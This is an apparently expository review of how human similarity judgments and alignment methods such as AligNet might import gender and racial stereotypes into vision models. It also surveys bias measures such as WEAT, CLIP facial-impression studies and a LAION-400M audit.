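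Researchers can instruct people to judge a particular kind of similarity. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups of people judged the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for or where one would find them. The researchers built a separate model of similarity from each group's answers. In THINGS, the annotators chose which kind of similarity to use, so the dataset mixes all three. The mixture matters for stereotypes because an annotator who thinks about where an object belongs and who uses it seems more likely to bring in gender roles than one who compares shapes.

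### Who the annotators are and how their answers combine

Both datasets come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the THINGS participants who reported a gender, about 60% were women, and those who gave their age were 37 on average. Andrews and colleagues accepted annotators from any country who passed a short English test, and acknowledge that their annotators were demographically unbalanced as a group.

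THINGS combines everyone's answers into a single set of dimensions, which hides real differences between people, as the averaged ratings of social groups do. Hebart and colleagues estimated consistency at about 68% between people and 86% within the same person. The second figure is probably too high, because people saw the repeated trio after only 16 to 20 others and may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

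Andrews and colleagues modeled these differences directly. Their model gives each annotator a weight between 0 and 1 for every dimension, and multiplies a face's scores by these weights before calculating similarity. Suppose an annotator sees a young woman, an elderly woman and a young man, and each face scores 1 on every dimension that applies to it. If the annotator's weights are 1 for "female" and 0.5 for "young", the two women have a similarity of 1 and the two young people have a similarity of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5, because the weight applies to both faces). The annotator would therefore tend to pair the two women. An annotator with the weights reversed would tend to pair the two young people.

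The researchers tested the weights on 80,300 judgments of 56 new faces. The model predicted 61.7% of choices when it used each annotator's own weights, and 52.8% when the researchers shuffled the annotators at random so that it used someone else's weights. They take this as evidence that annotators are not interchangeable.

The nine-point drop overstates the loss from pooling, because a model with no individual weights scored 57.5%. Using each person's own weights raised that score by about four points, and using another person's weights lowered it by about five. The four-point gain is the better evidence that people differ, because part of the five-point drop could come from weights fitted to someone's careless answers.

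Next, they tried to predict annotators' backgrounds from the weights alone. For each attribute, they took the two largest groups, such as Americans and Indians for nationality, and included only people with at least 200 judgments. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, while the AUC for nationality and regional ancestry was between 86% and 88%.

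This is a strong result, but it has more than one possible explanation. Americans and Indians may pay attention to different features of a face. One group may also have answered less consistently, and the model can account for erratic choices by lowering all of a person's weights. The AUC does not distinguish between these explanations or show which features each group relied on.

If the groups do attend to different features, a pooled target is a compromise that depends on how many people from each group signed up. Andrews and colleagues conclude that reducing bias requires diverse annotators. Recording who gave each answer, as they did, also lets researchers reweight the answers afterward.

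### Grouping by gender and linking gender to something else

A "female" dimension in a face dataset shows that people find women's faces alike, which is not in itself a stereotyped association. Similarity judgments can directly contain such an association only if annotators compare the two things it connects, such as a woman and a stethoscope. A View From Somewhere has only faces, so it can't link women to nursing or cooking.

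Some stereotypes could still affect judgments of facial similarity, including those that may lead annotators to see Black women as closer to men. An impression of character could also make two strangers look more alike. None of the 35 topics in the annotators' descriptions is a trait like warmth or competence, and most concern the face, hair and skin. But the researchers told annotators to judge by looks, and they removed derogatory or offensive descriptions before sorting the rest. Removing them is reasonable for a public dataset, but they were the descriptions most likely to reveal a stereotype.

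Demographic dimensions can also cause harm even when they don't encode a stereotype. Andrews and colleagues do not condone using their dimensions to classify people by gender or race, because doing so reinforces the idea that an image is enough to reveal someone's identity.

THINGS has the opposite limitation, with many objects and few people. Someone who pairs a handbag with a lipstick may be thinking of women, but the answer itself links only the two objects. Even an association with women need not be a stereotype. THINGS includes a corset, which is associated with women almost by definition because it is made mainly for them, whereas associating ovens with women would be a stereotype. The feminine dimension may contain both kinds of association, and we can't tell from its name in what proportion. E and colleagues cite the gender dimensions as a sign that such data can encode norms people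 may not want to pass on to models wholesale, and they advise checking datasets for bias before training on them.

The association score could be used to check this. THINGS includes some pictures of people, among them a boy and a baby. A researcher could group the pictures of women and girls and the pictures of men and boys, calculate a score for every object from the fitted similarities, then repeat the calculation with the feminine and masculine dimensions set to zero. Any remaining score would come from dimensions without a gender label, such as the one for tools. Because there is only one photograph of each kind of person, a single unusual picture could distort all the scores. A reliable test would need new judgments that include many pictures of people.

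## How training on judgments changes a model

The training method affects how far a stereotype could spread from judgments of objects to a model's encoding of people. For AligNet, published in *Nature* in 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large model, the teacher, to predict human choices. They then had the teacher answer millions of new odd-one-out questions and trained other models, the students, on its answers.

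### Fitting the teacher to human choices

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which learned from millions of images with accompanying text and encodes each image as a list of 1,152 numbers. The researchers froze the model and added one adjustable step at the end, which turns an image's list x into a new list x′:

x′ = Wx + b

W is a square table of weights, and b is a list of constants, the same for every image. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the old numbers, plus a constant. The weights on W's diagonal strengthen or weaken the old numbers, and the weights off the diagonal mix them with one another. Strictly, Wx + b is affine and only Wx is linear, but researchers often call the approach linear alignment with or without b.

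The similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists (the sum of the entry-by-entry products), as in Hebart and colleagues' model of THINGS. The three similarities in a trio are used to calculate a probability for each pair. Training adjusts W and b to bring these probabilities closer to people's choices.

Most trios in THINGS have only one person's answer, which doesn't show whether other people would agree. The researchers estimated how people's answers would split using VICE, a statistical model that gives each object an average and a variance on every dimension. They drew 50 sets of random values from VICE and averaged the resulting predictions. For example, the three pairs in a trio might get 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers.

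Training minimizes the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are people's estimated probabilities for the three pairs and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the model's, the divergence is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

It is zero when the two sets are identical and large when the model gives a low probability to a pair that people often choose.

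W has about 1.3 million weights, and THINGS has only 1,854 images. Training could therefore fit the judgments while scrambling much of what the teacher had learned before. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty:

λ × (sum of the squared differences between W and w̄I)

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, w̄ is the average of W's diagonal entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scaled identity w̄I multiplies every number by the same factor, which leaves the order of the similarities unchanged. The penalty is zero when W only rescales the whole list and grows as W reweights or mixes the numbers.

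The fitted map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7%.

### What the penalty protects

In their 2022 comparison of image models, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map with a different penalty, on the size of the weights in W. This penalty pulls W toward zero instead of toward the scaled identity, so it does nothing to preserve the model's original similarities.

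Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, called such a map naive and measured how much it damaged the model's representations. They used CLIP, another model trained on images and text, and found the most similar other photograph for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. After the naive map was applied, that photograph was still the most similar in only 12.2% of cases. The figure rose to 73.7% with the penalty that AligNet later adopted.

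They also developed the global-local transform, which minimizes a sum of three terms:

(1 − α) × mismatch with human choices + α × change in local similarities + λ × identity penalty

To measure the middle term, they converted each photograph's cosine similarities with all the others into probabilities, before and after applying the map, and compared the two sets. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of this term relative to the human judgments. In 76.3% of cases, a photograph's most similar photograph was the same before and after the map.

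Preserving these neighbors barely reduced alignment with human judgments. Both the naive map and the global-local transform raised a CLIP model's odd-one-out accuracy from 46.7% to about 60%. But when the model had to learn new categories from five examples each, the naive map lowered its average accuracy from 67.7% to 47.6%, while the global-local transform raised it to 69.9%.

The penalties mainly preserve fine distinctions while allowing the broad layout to change. Muttenthaler and colleagues separated the ten directions along which the images vary most from the other 758. The global-local result resembled the naive one along the ten and stayed closer to the original along the rest. If a model's contrast between masculine and feminine things is one of its broad directions, these penalties would do little to preserve it.

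### From the teacher to the students

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two models directly on THINGS, which mostly made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from a single example. Even on THINGS itself, they did less well than models trained with AligNet. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models overfit such a small set of images and lose many of their earlier skills.

The researchers therefore used the adjusted teacher to produce more data. They applied it to about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, sorted these into 500 clusters by similarity, and drew 10 million trios, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each trio, they recorded the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the three pairs, without collecting any human judgments.

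The students then learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by minimizing the KL divergence between those probabilities and their own, plus a penalty on how far their weights moved from their starting values. This training could change every weight in a student, about 87 million in the standard size, whereas the teacher's own weights had stayed frozen.

The choice of trios also affects the result. The students became clearly worse at learning from single examples when the researchers drew the photographs at random instead of by cluster. The clusters come from the adjusted teacher, so they reflect which photographs it groups as similar. If it put women's clothes and men's clothes in different clusters, for example, many trios would contrast the two, and the students would get more training in separating them.

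### What the human judgments add

AligNet made the students' judgments much more like people's. To test this at several levels of detail, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. On the coarse trios, which show three quite different things, the students' agreement with the majority answer rose from 35–57% to 66–69%.

They also became more reliable. Every student's accuracy improved on a test in which a model learns a category from some of its members and must recognize others, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that image models tend to misclassify. But the SigLIP models did slightly worse on corrupted images and on drawings and other artistic renditions.

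Some of these gains come from learning from a strong teacher rather than from human judgments. To separate the two effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a second set of students on the original SigLIP model's answers, without the adjustment to THINGS. The table gives accuracy on THINGS for three of the students, along with the result of fitting only a linear map to the student itself.

| Student | Before training | Taught by the unadjusted teacher | Linear map only | Full AligNet |
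|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, an image classifier | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained on images and text | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The classifier gained about 26 points from AligNet, and about half of this gain appeared without any human judgments. For DINOv2, a teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgments slightly reduced agreement with people, so the judgments account for the whole improvement. In tests of learning from a single example, most of the benefit came from the teacher and the training method. The adjusted teacher did better than the unadjusted one in 80 of 110 comparisons, but usually by a small margin.

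The same distinction matters for stereotypes. A student could pick up an association that the teacher had learned from captioned images, and the student's association score would then rise even if the THINGS judgments didn't contain that association. To attribute the rise to the human judgments, a researcher would have to show that the score rises more when the student learns from the adjusted teacher than from the unadjusted one.

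Besides cautioning about perfect alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may differ between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore the context in which people judge similarity. They suggest looking for ways to learn from human knowledge without imitating its imperfections. They do not say which imperfections they mean, but stereotypes are an obvious candidate.

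### From a handbag to a nurse

Training a model on judgments of objects could change an association it makes about people. Suppose a model represents each object with two numbers, the first for how useful it is for carrying things and the second for how feminine people consider its style. A briefcase gets (1.0, −0.4), a handbag (0.9, 0.6) and a necklace (0.1, 0.9).

The model gives a slightly higher probability to pairing the briefcase with the handbag than to people's choice, the handbag with the necklace. Rescaling both numbers equally would not change which pair is most similar. Doubling all the similarities, for instance, raises the probability of people's choice only from 41% to 45%. Training therefore has to give the second number more weight. If W multiplies the second number by √2 (about 1.41), its contribution to every similarity doubles, because each similarity multiplies two objects'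 second numbers together and both are scaled.

| Pair | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefcase, handbag | 0.66 | 42% | 0.42 | 29% |
| Handbag, necklace | 0.63 | 41% | 1.17 | 61% |
| Briefcase, necklace | −0.26 | 17% | −0.62 | 10% |

The map also applies to pictures of people. Suppose that in these pictures the second number encodes gender and the first encodes something unrelated, such as whether the person is at work. A nurse gets (0.8, 0.3), a woman (0.3, 0.8) and a man (0.3, −0.8).

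| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of nurse and woman | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cosine of nurse and man | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Association score of nurse | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The nurse's association with women becomes stronger even though nobody judged a picture of a person, mostly because the nurse's representation moves away from the man's. If the model encoded gender in a third number unrelated to the style of objects, the same reweighting would leave the nurse's score at 0.66.

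Some tests would miss this change. A mechanic at (0.8, −0.3) is the mirror image of the nurse, and the mechanic's score goes from −0.66 to −0.91. The gap between the two occupations widens from about 1.3 to 1.8, but the spread of all the scores grows in the same proportion. Caliskan and colleagues' effect size would so stay the same, even though gender now has more weight relative to other features. Researchers would also need to report the raw scores and compare their changes with changes in contrasts unrelated to gender.

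### What a linear map cannot do

A linear map can't introduce a distinction that is missing altogether from the model's representations. If the model produces the same list of numbers, x, for two images, then Wx + b is also the same for both, whatever W is. For example, if a model encodes male and female nurses identically, a linear map can't separate them.

However, W can mix two things that the model encodes separately, creating an association that reweighting alone could not. Suppose the first number in each representation stands for caring and the second for gender, with the nurse at (1, 0), the woman at (0, 1) and the man at (0, −1). The nurse's association score is zero. If W adds half of the first number to the second, the nurse moves to (1, 0.5) while the woman and man stay where they are, and the score rises to 0.89. Judgments that group objects used in caring with feminine objects,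 such as a stroller with a handbag, could push W in this direction.

In practice, a linear map can reproduce some topics better than others. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues could easily recover dimensions related to food and animals from models' representations, but had more trouble with those related to sports and royal objects. Their predictions were generally less accurate for dimensions that mattered less to people's choices. The feminine dimension of THINGS has only a moderate weight in such choices, so a linear map might reproduce it imperfectly.

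The effect of the global-local transform also depends on the type of model. It did not consistently help models trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the transform works only if a model already encodes the concepts people use to organize what they see, and that these classifiers may not encode them.

Fine-tuning changes the weights that compute the list, so a model can begin to encode differences that it did not encode before. This probably explains why the classifier in the table of students reached only 45.5% with a linear map but 60.5% with AligNet. For the other two students, which were trained on larger and more varied image collections, the linear map did almost as well as AligNet. Fine-tuning could therefore give a student a stereotyped association that no linear map could have produced from its original representation, if the teacher's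 answers contain that association.

### Conditions for importing a stereotype

Training on judgments of objects can strengthen a stereotype about people only if the model uses the same direction for objects and people. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in the list. In the handbag example, one direction encodes both the style of objects and the gender of people. Models trained on captioned images seem likely to have such directions, because women and feminine objects often appear together in pictures and text, but this is a guess until someone measures it in a particular model.

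The judgments must also give the shared direction more weight than the model does. If people had given style less weight than the model did, and training had halved the second number's contribution instead of doubling it, the nurse's score would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.45.

The penalty limits how much the map can change the representations. If people always pair the handbag with the necklace, the reweighting in the example reduces the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.49 and adds a penalty of about 0.09 × λ. With λ = 1, the improvement of 0.40 is much larger than the penalty. With λ = 10, the penalty would be 0.86, so training would produce a smaller reweighting, and the nurse's score would rise less. Weak regularization (a small λ) can therefore let the model import more bias. A strong penalty limits the change whether it reflects a stereotype or a useful correction.

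Finally, the change has to extend from objects to images with people. There is good evidence that linear maps carry over to new pictures of objects. The maps that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to THINGS in 2022 also improved agreement with two other sets of judgments, in which different people arranged 118 and 144 photographs on a screen by similarity.

For AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues selected pairs of same-category photographs whose similarity scores differed most between an aligned student and a student of the unadjusted teacher. They asked 49 people to rate how similar 200 of these pairs were in content, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned student's scores and at −0.12 with the other student's. The adjusted teacher's answers seem to reflect human judgment well beyond the 1,854 original images, at least for the content of everyday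 categories.

Neither result shows whether the change extends to gender or race. But ImageNet photographs of clothes, musical instruments and sports equipment often show someone wearing or using them. The teacher's answers about these photographs are therefore partly about people, and the students are trained on those answers without any check against human judgments of people.

AligNet training also moved the representations of living things closer together and away from those of nonliving things. If pictures of people moved with the animals, their cosine similarity to all kinds of objects would drop. A researcher who looked only at the cosine between pictures of women and ovens might conclude that a stereotype had weakened. The association score would be less misleading, because it subtracts the cosine for men, which would have dropped too.

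### When a majority becomes a rule

Suppose 60 of 100 people group a nurse with a woman and 40 group the nurse with a man. A model that learns this division perfectly gives the first pair a probability of 60%. But a system that always chooses the most probable pair will group the nurse with the woman every time.

The Levels results show that aligned models can follow the majority more closely than people do. Five people judged each trio, and Muttenthaler and colleagues measured human agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the other four. On coarse trios, the two matched 61.9% of the time, while the aligned students matched the majority answer 65.7% to 68.6% of the time.

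The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers compared the students with the majority of all five people, a somewhat steadier target than the majority of four. The students also exceeded human agreement on trios with two photographs from one category and one from another (at least 93%, against 89.2%), but fell below it on trios from a single category (59% to 63%, against 65.9%). Still, the pattern on coarse trios is what one would expect if the models had learned the average view without any one person's quirks.

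Training on estimated probabilities instead of single answers doesn't prevent this, but it helps the model retain information about disagreement. Before alignment, the students' uncertainty about coarse trios was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer, which is a sign of how unsure people were. Afterward, the correlation was about 0.5. The similarities therefore contain some record of which questions are hard for people, and a system could use it to give varied answers or to decline to choose. A search engine that only ranks images by similarity would still put the majority's association first for everyone, even if a large minority of the annotators had rejected it.

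### Aligned models become more alike

Before alignment, the students organized images quite differently depending on how their developers had trained them. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the students' representations were much more similar after alignment. With AligNet, the accuracy of seven students on THINGS rose from a range of 35% to 51% to a range of 59% to 63%.

Linear maps have a similar effect. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted a full matrix of weights to the THINGS judgments for each of 20 image models. They compared the resulting distances between all pairs of objects in each model with those in VICE, which stood in for human representations. All 20 models moved toward VICE, and those that started farthest away tended to change the most.

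Researchers tested how well they could still tell the 20 models apart after alignment. They used one aligned model at a time to generate artificial odd-one-out answers, with as much random variation as in human answers. They then fitted all 20 original models to these answers and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted new answers best. It did in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with 4.2 million trios for training, and in fewer than half with 100,000. Simpler maps, which could only reweight the numbers or used fewer weights, made the models easier to distinguish but worse at predicting people's choices.

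Avitan and Golan conclude that accuracy after flexible fitting is a poor guide to which model's representations are most like people's. It is an even poorer guide to bias, because so few of the pairs involve gender.

If the convergence includes social associations, different models aligned to the same judgments would also come to share the same stereotypes, and users could no longer avoid a bias by switching models. This would not necessarily make every model worse, because the effect depends on the biases each one started with.

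## The biases that models hold before alignment

How alignment changes a model's biases depends on what the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from text or images, mostly from the web. People wrote the text and chose the images, so models pick up many human associations from them, including stereotypes, before anyone gives them similarity judgments.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

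Caliskan and colleagues demonstrated this for words in 2017. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts. People are faster when they find the concepts similar, such as flowers and pleasant things, than when they find them different. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity between word embeddings instead of reaction time.

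The test compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, using two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word gets an association score, calculated with the pleasant and unpleasant words in place of the two groups. Suppose the scores are 0.10 for "rose", 0.06 for "tulip", −0.02 for "moth" and −0.06 for "wasp". The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.04, a difference of 0.12. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.063, gives an effect size of about 1.9.

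The effect size can't exceed 2. It would reach 2 if all the flowers had one score and all the insects had another, however small the gap between the two scores. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets' scores hardly overlap, but the association itself may still be weak.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly reshuffle the target words into two new sets and count how often the new sets differ by at least as much as the real ones. Four words can be split this way only six times, which is too few to rule out chance. Caliskan and colleagues used 25 flowers and 25 insects, which can be split in more than 100 trillion ways.

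They tested GloVe, a word embedding that represents each word as 300 numbers based on which words occur near it in 840 billion words of web text. The table compares some of the effect sizes they found with those from Implicit Association Tests on people.

| Target words | Attribute words | People | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
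| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Math, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |

All the associations have the same direction in GloVe as in people, but their sizes are not comparable, because the human figures measure differences in reaction time and GloVe's measure differences between words. The 1.81 for careers and families therefore does not show that GloVe is more biased than people are.

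The same method detected both harmless and harmful associations because GloVe learns them in the same way. Its only information about flowers or people is which words appear near which others. If the words around a set of names are less pleasant, the names end up farther from "love" and "peace", just as "wasp" does.

Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment. In that experiment, researchers sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The European American names were also closer to pleasant words in GloVe, with an effect size of 1.50. All the tests also gave large effects in word2vec, an embedding trained on news articles, and its gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.88 with those in GloVe.

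All of these tests used associations that psychologists had already documented, so they can't show what other associations an embedding contains. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents an algorithm that searches for biases without relying on known associations. In three public embeddings, it found biases concerning race, gender, religion, age and other attributes. Crowdworkers checked these biases, which largely matched human stereotypes. A method like this can also find biases that researchers wouldn't think to test for, such as one against certain Indian surnames.

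### Impressions of faces in CLIP

Models can also learn stereotypes from captioned images. CLIP is trained to bring the representation of a picture close to that of its caption, so researchers can calculate the cosine similarity between any picture and any phrase. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) used these similarities to test whether 43 CLIP models had learned the snap judgments people make about faces.

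The comparison data came from One Million Impressions, a dataset of 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people rated each face on each of 34 attributes by moving a slider between two opposites, such as trustworthy and untrustworthy. The people in the pictures don't exist, so the ratings can only describe the impression a face makes.

For the attribute "outgoing", the researchers took each face's cosine with "a photo of someone who is outgoing" and subtracted its cosine with "a photo of someone who is shy". This is the association score with a phrase in place of each group. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the average human ratings.

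Some of the models were trained on systematically different numbers of captioned images. The table gives the average correlation for nine models at each dataset size.

| Attribute | 80 million images | 400 million images | 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
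| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

Even the smallest dataset was enough for the models to learn which faces people see as happy or female, but human-like impressions of trustworthiness appeared only in models trained on 2 billion images. Because a face gives no reliable evidence of trustworthiness, the models with more data had come closer to a human bias.

The more people agreed about an attribute, the more closely the models matched their ratings. Across the 34 attributes, this correlation was 0.72 to 0.76 in the three families of models. Wolfe and colleagues also fitted a regression with human agreement, model size, dataset size and number of training examples as predictors. Human agreement had by far the largest effect and dataset size had a smaller one. They detected no effect of model size or number of training examples.

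They conclude that models learn a bias to the extent that a society shares it. This is plausible, because an impression that many people share should turn up in many captions. But people also agree most about things they can see, such as a smile or long hair, which are easier to learn from pictures. Some of the link between human agreement and model bias may also be statistical, because average ratings are less reliable when raters disagree, and no model can match unreliable ratings closely.

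Exceptions included ratings of how Black or white a face looked, which the models matched much less well than human agreement would predict. In the models with the most data, the correlation was 0.41 for "Black" and 0.00 for "white". Captions may seldom mention that someone is white, which could explain the result for "white" but not the low correlation for "Black".

Wolfe and colleagues also examined which impressions go together. They correlated every pair of attributes in the human ratings and in each model, then compared the resulting tables. Models trained on more data had tables more like the human one, with most of the change between 80 million and 400 million images. Gender, age, sexuality and smugness formed a cluster in both people and a widely used CLIP model. But people tended to see cute faces as trustworthy, while in CLIP trustworthiness was associated with looking smart and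 happy.

### Separating race and gender from a smile

Photographs of different groups often differ in other ways. If young people smile more in photographs, a model that associates smiling with warmth will seem to favor the young. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, avoided this problem with synthetic faces that vary in one respect at a time. They started from 100 faces and made six versions of each, a man and a woman who were Asian, Black or white. Each version has 30 variants that differ in age, smile, lighting or pose, for 18,000 images in total.

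The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each image and phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", taking the adjectives from the stereotype content model and the ABC model. They then subtracted the image's similarity to the same phrase without the adjective, because CLIP placed some groups closer than others even to "a photo of a person". Images of Asian women were closest to these neutral phrases, and images of Black men were farthest.

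The researchers took pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and calculated how much CLIP's impression changed. Smiling changed it more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age. Race and gender also had systematic effects. CLIP's impressions of Black women were especially extreme, across ages and facial expressions.

Lighting mostly moved positive and negative traits up or down together (a correlation of 0.93), so a score that subtracts one from the other would cancel much of its effect, but not the effect of a smile. Using the same photographs before and after alignment doesn't fully solve the problem either. If alignment made a model respond more strongly to smiles, groups that smile more in the test photographs would seem to become warmer, even if the model's treatment of the groups had not changed.

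### Tracing the biases to the training data

Researchers long assumed that such biases come from the training data, but they lacked the labels to measure the connection. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) supplied these labels for a public set of about 400 million captioned images that developers have used to train CLIP models. Their software detected 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify, and labeled each person's apparent gender and race or ethnicity. On a sample of 648 images, the software's race labels matched those of two human annotators almost as closely as the annotators' labels matched each other.

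About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women. More than half had no clear label for race. Among the rest, White people were roughly four times as common as Black people, the next largest group.

The researchers then collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men's share of these images was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. Black people's share was 51% higher, Middle Eastern people's was about three times as high, and white people's was 22% lower. A model trained to match these images with their captions would likely learn to associate Middle Eastern men with crime.

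Girrbach and colleagues tested how far gender bias carries over from data to models, using 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they took the images that had the word in their caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with the word's gender association in CLIP, which they calculated from the word's cosine similarity to pictures of women and men.

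The share of women predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures. It also predicted about 64% of the variation in the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, measured as the share of women among 100 generated pictures per word. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images combined the words with people who were not white.

These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain a model on altered data. Indirect links may explain some of the remaining variation. If pictures of aprons often show women and captions about bakers often mention aprons, the model could associate "baker" with women even if half the bakers in the pictures are men. Training may also amplify some associations.

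Even so, the audit supports the guess that models trained on captioned images link gender to other things that appear in the pictures. AligNet's teacher, SigLIP, is such a model. But Girrbach and colleagues tested words for people, so any link between women and objects such as handbags or ovens still needs to be measured separately.

### Gender in words that don't describe people

Guilbeault and Desikan found evidence that gender affects how language models represent many things besides people. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), they compared the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases with people's ratings of how concrete each one is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

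They measured gender associations in 12 language models, from word2vec to a recent embedding model from OpenAI. In each model, they subtracted the representation of "woman" from that of "man", did the same for four similar pairs such as "girl" and "boy", and averaged the five differences to get a direction from feminine to masculine. They measured a term's gender association as its cosine with that direction.

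Terms with more masculine associations tended to be more abstract in all 12 models. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. The average correlation between concreteness and gender was only −0.17, so they share about 3% of their variation. The correlation was about half as strong for single words.

The association between abstractness and masculinity is small but widespread. The researchers removed nouns for people and words that are gendered by definition, then sorted the remaining words into 35 areas of meaning. In 33 of them, the most abstract third of the words was more masculine than the most concrete third. Among words for communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were at the feminine, concrete end, and "justify" and "vindicate" were at the masculine, abstract end.

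For judgments of objects to change how a model represents people, the model must use the same direction for both. A direction calculated from words for men and women does also order words unrelated to either. However, this evidence comes from text, and THINGS contains only concrete objects, so judgments of them can reflect little gender bias.

The pattern might come from the images people use to illustrate words. Guilbeault and Desikan collected more than 11 million images from Google by searching for some 40,000 words. Faces appeared in 12.8% of the images for the most abstract quarter of words and 10.1% for the most concrete quarter, and 67% of all the faces were male. If people illustrate abstract ideas with pictures of people, and most of those people are men, abstract words will become associated with men.

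The researchers also analyzed the words that people and three language models gave in response to cue words. More abstract cues led to more masculine answers, with an average correlation of −0.18 for people and between −0.14 and −0.22 for the models. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they scored the gender of the answers using embeddings that already place abstract words closer to men. The result could therefore arise because abstract cues elicit abstract answers.

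### Gender in neutral descriptions

Some developers try to avoid assumptions about gender by having models describe a person's appearance instead of calling the person a man or a woman. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether such descriptions are neutral. They collected 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", from language models, novels and volunteers.

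The researchers asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say each description of a woman, a man or a non-binary person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody rated the same description for more than one gender. Based on the 14,706 ratings, 53% of the descriptions were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. Because the question was about what someone might say, it measures knowledge of an association, not agreement with it. Some of the associations may also reflect real differences in average appearance.

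Wan and colleagues then asked 16 language models the same question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.67, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest, at 0.17. The models chose ratings of 6 and 7 less often than people did, and most matched people's associations with women better than their associations with men.

Further training to follow instructions brought the size of the models' ratings closer to people's, but didn't consistently improve how the models ranked the descriptions. Some models with this training also refused to answer, mostly when the question was about non-binary people, and a refusal can hide an association without removing it.

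### Do association tests predict behavior?

Most of this evidence describes what models encode, and a standard objection is that such measures predict behavior poorly. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word embeddings with many levels of bias, built systems on top of them, and compared the embeddings' WEAT effect sizes with the systems' bias. They found no correlation in most cases.

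Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measurements often concerned different biases. For example, the WEAT might measure whether words for math are closer to words for men than words for the arts are, while the test of the system measured whether it assumed that doctors are men. The second test uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The system has to work out whom "he" refers to, and its bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

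Katô and Miyao repeated the comparison with words taken from each test of behavior, so that both measurements concerned the same bias. They found moderate to high correlations for some measures of behavior but little or no correlation for others. Matching the words helps, but it doesn't make the WEAT a reliable substitute for testing the system.

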